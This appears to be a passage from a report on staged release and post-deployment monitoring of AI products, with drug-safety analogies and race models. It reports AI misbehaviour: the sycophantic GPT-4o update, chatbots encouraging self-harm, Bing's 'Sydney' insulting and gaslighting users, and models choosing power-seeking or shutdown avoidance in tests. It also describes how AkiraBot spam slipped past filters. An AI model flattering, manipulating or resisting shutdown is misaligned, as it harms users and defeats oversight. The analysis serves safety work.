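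For example, suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of test queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen from four to three, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it will fall by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have about a 1 in 50 chance of producing a bad answer, even though a test of 1,000 queries may have produced none.

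To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples to predict the worst query in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those of a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries were too low 72 per cent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

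A forecast that is off by as much as a factor of ten can still be good enough to decide whether to move to the next stage. Suppose a developer would accept one failure in a million. If the forecast is one in a thousand, the developer can safely stop, because even a tenfold error would leave the failure rate far above the limit. A forecast of one in two million is much less informative, because the true rate could be on either side of the limit.

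Most of these checks were also easier than the real task because they measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, while a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telling keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts. The researchers also accurately forecast when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but only on multiple-choice questions that the same model had written.

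The most important assumption is that later queries will be of the same kind as those in the test. The researchers did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They suggest running the forecast continuously during deployment, which would suit a staged release. The developer could use this month's queries to estimate how bad the worst of next month's might be, and stop widening access if the forecast crossed a limit. The developer would still need a new forecast whenever it admitted a different kind of user.

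A developer may also want to see what a rare failure would look like. It can search for one by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves, but Jones and colleagues warn that this can turn up failures too improbable to matter and miss others that will occur. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour with little compute. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat a simple baseline, which samples the model's answers until it has collected some real examples and then trains a copy of the model to produce more. Because the baseline has to sample many answers to find its first examples, very rare behaviour still takes a lot of compute to study.

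### How long to wait

Some harms take time to develop, and the best evidence of how long comes from medicine. A phase 1 drug trial usually involves 20 to 100 people, a phase 2 trial up to several hundred, and a phase 3 trial roughly 300 to 3,000. Even if none of 3,000 people given a drug suffered liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000.

Many drugs reach the market on less evidence than that. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that most of the trials on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. For drugs that got accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018, *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports a median of 164 patients in the trials that supported approval. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them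 had could still affect one patient in 55. The trials that companies ran after approval to confirm the benefit had a median of 520 patients.

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and recorded the agency's safety actions on them up to February 2017. Fricker, writing for the cancer news service ecancer, reports three withdrawals, 59 safety communications and 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label. The researchers estimated that 30.8 per cent of the medicines had at least one such event within ten years of approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

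European regulators had a similar experience. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 medicines approved in the same decade. By April 2013, 53 of them had a safety communication or withdrawal in at least one of four countries. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. That count includes lesser warnings, so the two shares are not directly comparable, but a higher share is what one would expect when regulators accept smaller trials.

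Regulators withdrew only three of the 222 medicines, and doctors went on prescribing most of the others with better instructions, so these figures do not mean that a third of drug approvals were mistakes. But drug trials are far more carefully designed than any AI preview, and they still missed many problems that appeared only in later use, some of them after many years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of getting a boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years, and that half of the new warnings come in the first seven.

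For AI products, a stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to develop, plus the time it takes someone to notice and report it. Suppose a companion chatbot makes some users withdraw from their friends, and half of them do so within six months. If the risk is steady over time, a two-month stage will catch about a fifth of the cases, and the developer can compensate by including five times as many users. But if nobody withdraws in the first three months, a two-month stage will find no cases, however many users it includes.

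Total hours of use can therefore be misleading. Twelve thousand people who use a chatbot for one month and a thousand who use it for a year both add up to 12,000 months of use, but only the smaller group can show what happens in the tenth month. A developer should report how many people have used the product for the full period. It should also consider the time of year, because a homework assistant that works well for pupils in July has not yet been tested during exam season.

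AI companies replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs. Anthropic released its three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and none remained the newest for four months. A developer that wants to find harms that appear slowly should follow the same people as they move from one version to the next. It may not be able to tell which version caused a harm, but it will learn that the harm exists. It doesn't have to delay every release while it waits for such harms to appear, as long as it can still correct them.

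### Harms that no sample size will reveal

Some harms appear only when nearly everybody uses a product. If one job applicant uses AI to write a polished cover letter, they gain a small advantage. If every applicant does, the employer can no longer learn much from the letters and may rely more on personal contacts, which hurts applicants who have none. A preview with 50,000 people scattered across a country would show the advantage but not this harm.

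A developer can look for such effects by giving the product to almost everyone in one town or one university. But people in one town resemble and influence each other, so for this purpose a town of 50,000 people is closer to one observation than to 50,000. The developer would need several towns with the product, and similar towns without it for comparison. Even this design would miss effects that depend on the national labour market.

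Attackers create a different problem because they can choose when to act. A criminal who finds a way past a model's safeguards during a preview has good reason to keep it secret. Using it would alert the developer, who could fix the fault while few people had access. After general release, the same method might be worth much more. A preview without attacks is therefore weak evidence about later attacks, and the rule of three does not apply because the probability p changes when the stage ends. Paying skilled outsiders to attack the model helps because it gives some of them a reason to reveal what they find.

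Experts seem to share some of these doubts about staging. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 specialists rated 27 safety measures. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination and bias. They said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, and chose the ten they thought would work best together.

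Deploying powerful models in stages got moderate support. Sixty-two per cent of respondents agreed that it would be effective against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 59 per cent against disruption of critical sectors, 58 per cent against harmful bias and 51 per cent against damage to democratic processes. Hardly anyone thought it infeasible. Forty-one per cent put it in their top ten measures, compared with 64 per cent for independent audits before deployment. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had more support for every risk, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing that they would be effective.

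The figure for democratic processes may be low because the experts were thinking of harms that depend on mass use, though the ratings alone cannot confirm that. In their comments, several experts worried about relying too heavily on particular technical measures and wanted a broader mix that included outside oversight. Some also doubted that assessments before release could predict every risk, especially unforeseen or fast-changing ones, which is a reason to keep monitoring a technology after release.

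The survey probably overstates how well staged deployment works as companies now practise it. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Only a quarter of the 303 people they invited took part, and 8 per cent of those worked in industry, where people are more likely to have run a preview. The ratings are also opinions about whether staging works, so they don't show how many users a stage needs.

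### How quickly to widen access

The size of one stage also limits how much harm the next can do. Suppose 5,000 people use a product without a serious case, so the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,667. The developer should then expect at most about six cases in a stage of 10,000 people, or 30 in a stage of 50,000. If each stage has no serious cases, the upper limit on the rate falls in proportion to the stage's size, so the developer can increase the number of users by the same factor again without raising the maximum number of cases it should expect.

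Widening access in smaller steps takes longer. Going from 5,000 users to 1.2 billion takes 18 stages if each is twice the size of the last, but only six if each is up to ten times as large. At a month per stage, the first takes a year and a half and the second six months. A developer could reasonably take the larger steps if the worst likely outcome is a wrong invoice that it can refund. If a case might mean a death, even a few cases would be too many, and the developer needs stronger evidence from elsewhere before it widens access at all.

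The developer should choose these numbers before the stage begins, because once it has 3,000 enthusiastic users and no complaints, it will be tempted to decide that 3,000 was enough. It should also use a realistic estimate of the share of harms its monitoring catches. If monitoring catches only a fifth of cases, expanding from 5,000 to 50,000 users could harm 150 people, and the developer would hear about only 30 of them.

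## Collecting feedback and deciding what it means

A developer can learn about more of the harms by collecting feedback in several ways, since each way misses different harms. Most of these methods require a person or a program to read what users wrote, so better monitoring usually reduces users' privacy somewhat.

### What each channel catches and misses

Automatic classifiers, like those on Fable 5, check more interactions than any other method of collecting feedback. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how developers arrange them in layers. Fast classifiers check requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for problems the fast checks may have missed.

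A classifier finds only the kinds of harm it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the company's classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked to have it translated. They also wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. As with the GPT-2 detector, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that was right 99 per cent of the time would raise about a hundred false alarms for every such message it caught. Staff who checked every alarm would read a great many private conversations in which nothing was wrong.

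Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, partly to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. Claude models summarise each conversation without private details, group similar conversations and give each group a title. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough different users or conversations. This method is much less intrusive than reading the conversations, but the minimum group size hides anything that happens to only a few people. The privacy protection is limited, because authorised safety staff can trace a worrying group back to individual accounts.

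Users notice many problems that programs miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. User reports work well when an answer is plainly wrong or offensive, but badly when the user likes a harmful answer or the product harms somebody who doesn't use it. Users give up little privacy by reporting because they choose what to send, though a conversation they send can also reveal private information about someone else, such as a sister's illness.

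A single complaint seldom shows whether a fault is common, so *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from many individuals. Some developers may not make reporting easy enough for that. Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of 11 developers clearly described a channel for reports in their published safety frameworks. The other five may have channels that their frameworks do not clearly describe.

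Staff and expert testers can recognise that something is wrong before anybody has defined the problem. If they invent their own conversations, they also avoid intruding on users' privacy. But there are few of them, they differ from ordinary users, and they may disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge answers to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

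Outside researchers bring skills and suspicions that the developer's staff may lack. Eight of the 11 developers clearly offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting faults. Bounties attract people who are good at breaking into systems and who look for the faults that earn money. A security bounty doesn't cover harms such as a chatbot making lonely people lonelier. Outsiders usually can't see the developer's logs, which protects users but means researchers have to guess how common a fault is. Anthropic has tried a compromise in which three outside research groups designed studies using grouped data from Anthropic Insights.

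Some misuse becomes visible only when investigators connect many requests or accounts. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Many of these networks' requests, such as translating a text or changing code, could have been innocent, so the investigators looked for patterns of behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community". On its own, a request to publicise an institute would look like ordinary marketing.

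One company's investigators see only part of such an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind it may use different companies' models for different steps. Investigations are also more intrusive than any other channel, since staff read particular account holders' conversations and may give those conversations to the police.

OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025, when its automatic system flagged an account and human reviewers banned the user. They did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as DW reported. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria,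 it would have referred the account to the police. OpenAI discovered the user's second account only after the attack.

In this case the classifier and the reviewers both flagged the user, but the threshold for calling the police was too high. Lowering it will also give the police private conversations from more people who would never have hurt anyone.

Public incident reports can reveal harms that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. They over-represent dramatic events reported in English, and they can expose victims who never agreed to publicity. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how many people use the product and how often it harms them. They searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide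 or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries covered many conversations, and the researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Laws requiring companies to report incidents should make these records more complete, but many near misses will still go unrecorded. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened.

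### AkiraBot

A spam program called AkiraBot shows how misuse can get past most of these channels. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes in *AkiraBot* how the program copied text from a small business's website and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with instructions to write a marketing message. The reply described the business, so it looked as if a person had written it. AkiraBot then posted the message through the site's contact form or chat window to advertise dubious services for improving search rankings. Because each message was different, spam filters could not block them as easily as a single message sent to thousands of people.

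The oldest files SentinelLABS found dated from September 2024. By January 2025, the program's logs listed more than 80,000 websites it had successfully spammed, and across all the logs it had targeted more than 420,000. OpenAI disabled the account's access after SentinelLABS reported it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the activity went unnoticed for four months. It may have gone unnoticed for longer, since SentinelLABS found signs of activity up to April 2025, when it published its findings.

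A classifier that checked one request at a time had little chance of catching this, because honest businesses also ask for marketing messages. The volume didn't stand out either, since eighty thousand messages in four months is about 650 a day, which a legitimate company could easily send. User reports could not help because the spammer was the user, and the shopkeepers who received the messages had no obvious way to tell which company's model had written them. The public record came even later, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026) dates from February 2026, ten months after SentinelLABS published its report.

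OpenAI would have had a better chance of detecting AkiraBot if it had examined what each customer did over several weeks. Every version of AkiraBot used one of the same two API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account to OpenAI. In September 2024, the month of the earliest AkiraBot files, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were also writing spam to improve search rankings. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though no individual conversation did. Such checks raise the same privacy problem as Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable traffic, because the developer has to keep requests in order to connect them.

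SentinelLABS found the spam because it had copies of the program and its logs, which OpenAI would not normally see. A developer therefore needs a quick way for outsiders to report misuse, even if its own monitoring is good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AkiraBot mostly harmed people who were not using OpenAI's products. The same month that SentinelLABS exposed AkiraBot, OpenAI released a product with a fault that affected its own users, although it had tested the product on some of them first.

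The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It appeared in an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the answers they write and adjusting the models to write more answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that for this update the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

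The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions rather than live users. The company then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way and that a version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

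The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI chose to go with favourable figures from users over the testers' impressions.

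OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

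The rollback did not entirely remove the sycophancy, because the March version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had this problem. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those improvements.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an impression and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and improve its other tests. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers before launch and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It followed up on some of this in October 2025, when it said that its standard safety tests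 for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

### Measuring whether users like a product

Before OpenAI released the update to everyone, it gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at the results. It measured whether users liked the model but did not check whether it harmed them.

People often like answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic answers made participants less inclined to act considerately towards others, but participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that used ratings to choose between the two kinds of answer would therefore choose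 the sycophantic ones, despite their harmful effect.

Ratings can also fail to detect an improvement in safety. In 2026 OpenAI tested short safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks emerging over several messages. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. These tests showed that the summaries did not annoy people, but could not show whether the summaries prevented harm.

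How often people return is an even less reliable measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company should not take more frequent use as evidence that users are doing well.

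OpenAI had enough information to look for the harm directly. Its public guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of distress. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, had found in about 2020 that its technology sometimes gave disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", which would make it a discounted harm.

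Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases suggest that OpenAI needed to monitor distress in every version, since the HH version was available for only a few days and can't have been involved in most of them. They do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises.

A small test group would have been inadequate even with a better measure. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random group of 10,000 would include about seven such people. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen as likely to produce bad answers. A developer can run these tests on every candidate model without waiting for a vulnerable person to encounter the fault.

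### How to write a gate

Before seeing any results, a developer should decide what would stop the release, which makes it less likely to mistake popularity for safety. It should write down the harm it is worried about, the signal that would reveal it, and the threshold at which it will act. It should also name the person who will decide, set a deadline for action, and plan the rollback.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful template for describing the harm: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the group at risk, O is what exposes it to the harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period. For example, staff could ask, "Among users who ask for personal advice with memory switched on, how many receive encouragement for a dangerous plan in eight weeks?" This question specifies whom to study and what to count, whereas "Is memory safe?" is too vague to answer.

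The signal has to change when the harm becomes more common. A developer can check this by testing the signal on an old version known to be bad. If a proposed measure of sycophancy gave HH a good score, the developer would need a different measure. The developer should also decide in advance how much weight to give testers' impressions. It could, for example, hold a release if two expert testers independently raise the same concern.

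The rollback plan should name a version that the developer has checked for the same harm. GG would have failed that check. The developer should also rehearse the rollback, because users remain exposed until it is complete.

A hypothetical developer plans to release a chatbot that remembers what users told it in earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the developer worries that the chatbot will encourage users' bad plans. It also worries that the chatbot will show one user's memories to another. It recruits 20,000 adult volunteers for an eight-week trial and switches memory on for a random half of them. The volunteers agree to let reviewers read some of their conversations with names removed.

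| | Encouraging a harmful plan | Revealing another user's memories |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Reviewers read one request for advice from each of 5,000 users with memory and 5,000 without | Automatic checks and user reports |
| Threshold | 1 extra bad conversation per 100 | 1 confirmed case |
| Who decides | Head of safety | Engineer on duty |
| Deadline | 5 working days after the stage ends | 1 hour after confirmation |
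| Rollback plan | Switch memory off and let users delete what it stored | Switch memory off, lock stored memories and tell those affected |

Reviewers do not know which users have the memory feature. They choose conversations from the last two weeks, when the chatbot has had time to learn about the users, and read only one per user so that a few talkative people do not dominate the result.

The difference between the groups will be partly due to chance. If p₁ is the share of bad conversations with memory, p₂ is the share without it and n is the number of conversations in each group, the 95 per cent range for the true difference is approximately

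(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

The developer widens access if the whole range is below 1 extra bad conversation per 100, and withdraws memory if the whole range is above 1. Otherwise, it leaves access unchanged. Here are three possible results.

| Bad conversations with memory | Bad conversations without memory | Extra per 100 | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Widen |
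| 140 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Hold |
| 200 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Withdraw |

The middle result is the most likely to cause an argument. People eager to launch will point out that the measured difference is below the threshold, but the true difference could easily be above it. The developer should therefore admit no new users while it reads more conversations or improves the model. It should also limit itself to one extension, because a developer that repeats a borderline test often enough will eventually pass by luck.

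Reviewers will miss some bad conversations. If they miss a fifth of them in both groups, the true difference will be a quarter larger than the measured one. The top of the range in the first result would then rise from about 0.76 to 0.95, which is still below the threshold, so the developer could widen access. If reviewers missed two fifths, the top of the range would be above the threshold, and the developer could not widen access.

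A critic may think that one extra bad conversation per 100 is far too many, so the developer has to defend that figure by weighing the harm against the benefits of memory. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it before anyone knows the result. The second column of the gate also needs evidence from outside the stage. By the rule of three, even if 10,000 users had no leak, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, so engineers should also try to make the system reveal memories before the stage begins.

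### Why each update needs its own stage

A developer that has passed a gate with one version will be tempted to send later updates to everyone at once. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and expected the one in April 2025 to be fairly subtle. It concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The changes in an update can interact, so the developer needs to test them together even if it has tested each one separately.

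Staged release applies to anything that changes how the product behaves, including the system prompt. OpenAI's emergency edit that Sunday night worked quickly because the prompt affects every conversation, but a careless edit would spread just as fast. CrowdStrike took this kind of risk when it released its program in stages but sent configuration files to everyone at once.

Small changes can add up, as with the GPT-2 releases, so the developer should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one. Five updates that each added one bad conversation per 100 would raise the invented chatbot's rate from 2 per 100 to 7. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem because GG was already too sycophantic to be a good standard for HH.

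Staging every update also delays improvements. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's standard model, to respond better to people in distress. An automated grader found that the new version behaved as intended in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27 per cent for the old one. Holding the update for two months would have given people in distress two more months of worse answers. A short stage makes sense when a test of the harm itself shows such a large improvement, provided the developer keeps the old version ready in case something else gets worse. OpenAI did not publish its safety results for the update until 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so outsiders could not examine them before the release.

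A product can also become more dangerous without an update, because people change how they use it. OpenAI said after the April episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A model that passed its gate when most users wanted homework help may fail it once many users ask for advice about something like a divorce. The developer should therefore repeat its measurements every few months, even if it has not changed the product.

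## How commercial pressure weakens the decision to wait

A company may set careful conditions for expanding a release and then ignore them because a rival is about to launch. If it waits, it loses sales straight away, while much of the harm that waiting would prevent falls on other people.

### Two firms that can wait or ship

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built a shopping agent and received a few worrying reports from its preview. Each firm can wait three months to investigate or ship now. The table shows their profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first.

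| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| A ships | 13, 1 | 6, 6 |

If both firms wait, they fix their agents and share the market. If only one ships, it wins customers who will be slow to switch later. If both ship, neither gains a lead and both pay for refunds and repairs.

When firm B waits, firm A earns 13 by shipping and 10 by waiting. When B ships, A earns 6 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A therefore earns more by shipping, whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both ship and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. These figures are the firms' own profits and exclude any losses to customers.

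Waiting can become stable if shipping early costs enough. Suppose a firm that ships expects to lose another £4 million through fines, lawsuits or damage to its reputation. It then earns £9 million if it ships alone and £2 million if both ship. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, it expects 10p + 1(1 − p) from waiting and 9p + 2(1 − p) from shipping. Waiting is better when p is above 0.5, so each firm will wait only if it thinks the other probably will too. If the extra cost is below £3 million, shipping is always better, and if it is above £5 million, waiting is always better.

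Firms may also wait without any extra cost if they expect to face each other again. Suppose firm B will keep waiting until firm A ships early, and will never wait again after that. By shipping early, A gains £3 million now and loses £4 million in every later round. A does better to wait if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 43 per cent. AI companies release models every few months, which helps to sustain this arrangement. But it fails if a firm cannot tell whether its rival waited, or believes that the next model will decide which firm wins.

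### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

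Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

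s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Suppose μ is 2, so a team's capability can put it up to two points ahead, while dropping every precaution gains it only one point. If e is 1, the model gives these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
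| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually mean more danger. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that have no information falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. In the model, if enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is 0.3 points ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. This is relevant to AI companies because public leaderboards show them how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

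The model is useful for showing which conditions make a race more dangerous, but these percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single finishing line and teams that know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds. The teams also cannot release something small, learn from it and correct it, as they could with staged deployment.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for ways out of such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They used a table like the one for the shopping agents, in which a company earns a if both companies develop responsibly, b if it alone does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. Developing responsibly is rational when

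p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is again the chance that the rival will cooperate. Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes cooperation more likely. An independent inspector could raise p by confirming that a rival really is waiting, and a fine for careless releases would lower c and d.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, since they also profit from reaching the market early. They think the main reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, regulators may not be able to either, and many of the people harmed are not customers.

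They assume that several companies are at similar stages of development and that going first brings at least a moderate advantage. They accept that the second assumption may be wrong, because a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and knows more about what customers want. Where that is true, a company loses little by waiting. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible but useful as a worst case.

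A company can publish which safety tests it ran and when it delayed a release without revealing how close its next model is to completion. So the proposal that companies be more open so that rivals can trust them need not conflict with the finding that information makes races more dangerous.

### Less time for testing

A company in a hurry can save time by shortening its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. It had given testers of GPT-4 six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in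 ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

OpenAI replied that it had automated much of its testing, and its head of safety systems said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is partly reasonable, because automated tests can run thousands of tasks overnight and people who have already tested GPT-4 know better where to look. But people still need time to find out what a model can do by using it. According to a source cited by Windows Central, GPT-4's testers found dangerous abilities two months into their work, so testers given one week would have had to find them almost nine times as fast.

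The Financial Times also reported two ways of saving effort that are harder to see from outside. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to test how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and said these were nearly identical to the final models. That same month, it released the GPT-4o update, in which changes that had looked harmless separately combined to make the model sycophantic, so tests on a nearly identical checkpoint could still miss a problem in the final model.

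### Early warnings passed over: Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, and let people in from a waitlist. Within days, users found that it could become hostile. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

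A user in India had described something similar 11 weeks before the launch, so Microsoft did not need a lab to discover these problems. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing and gaslighting in the forum thread as in the later complaints.

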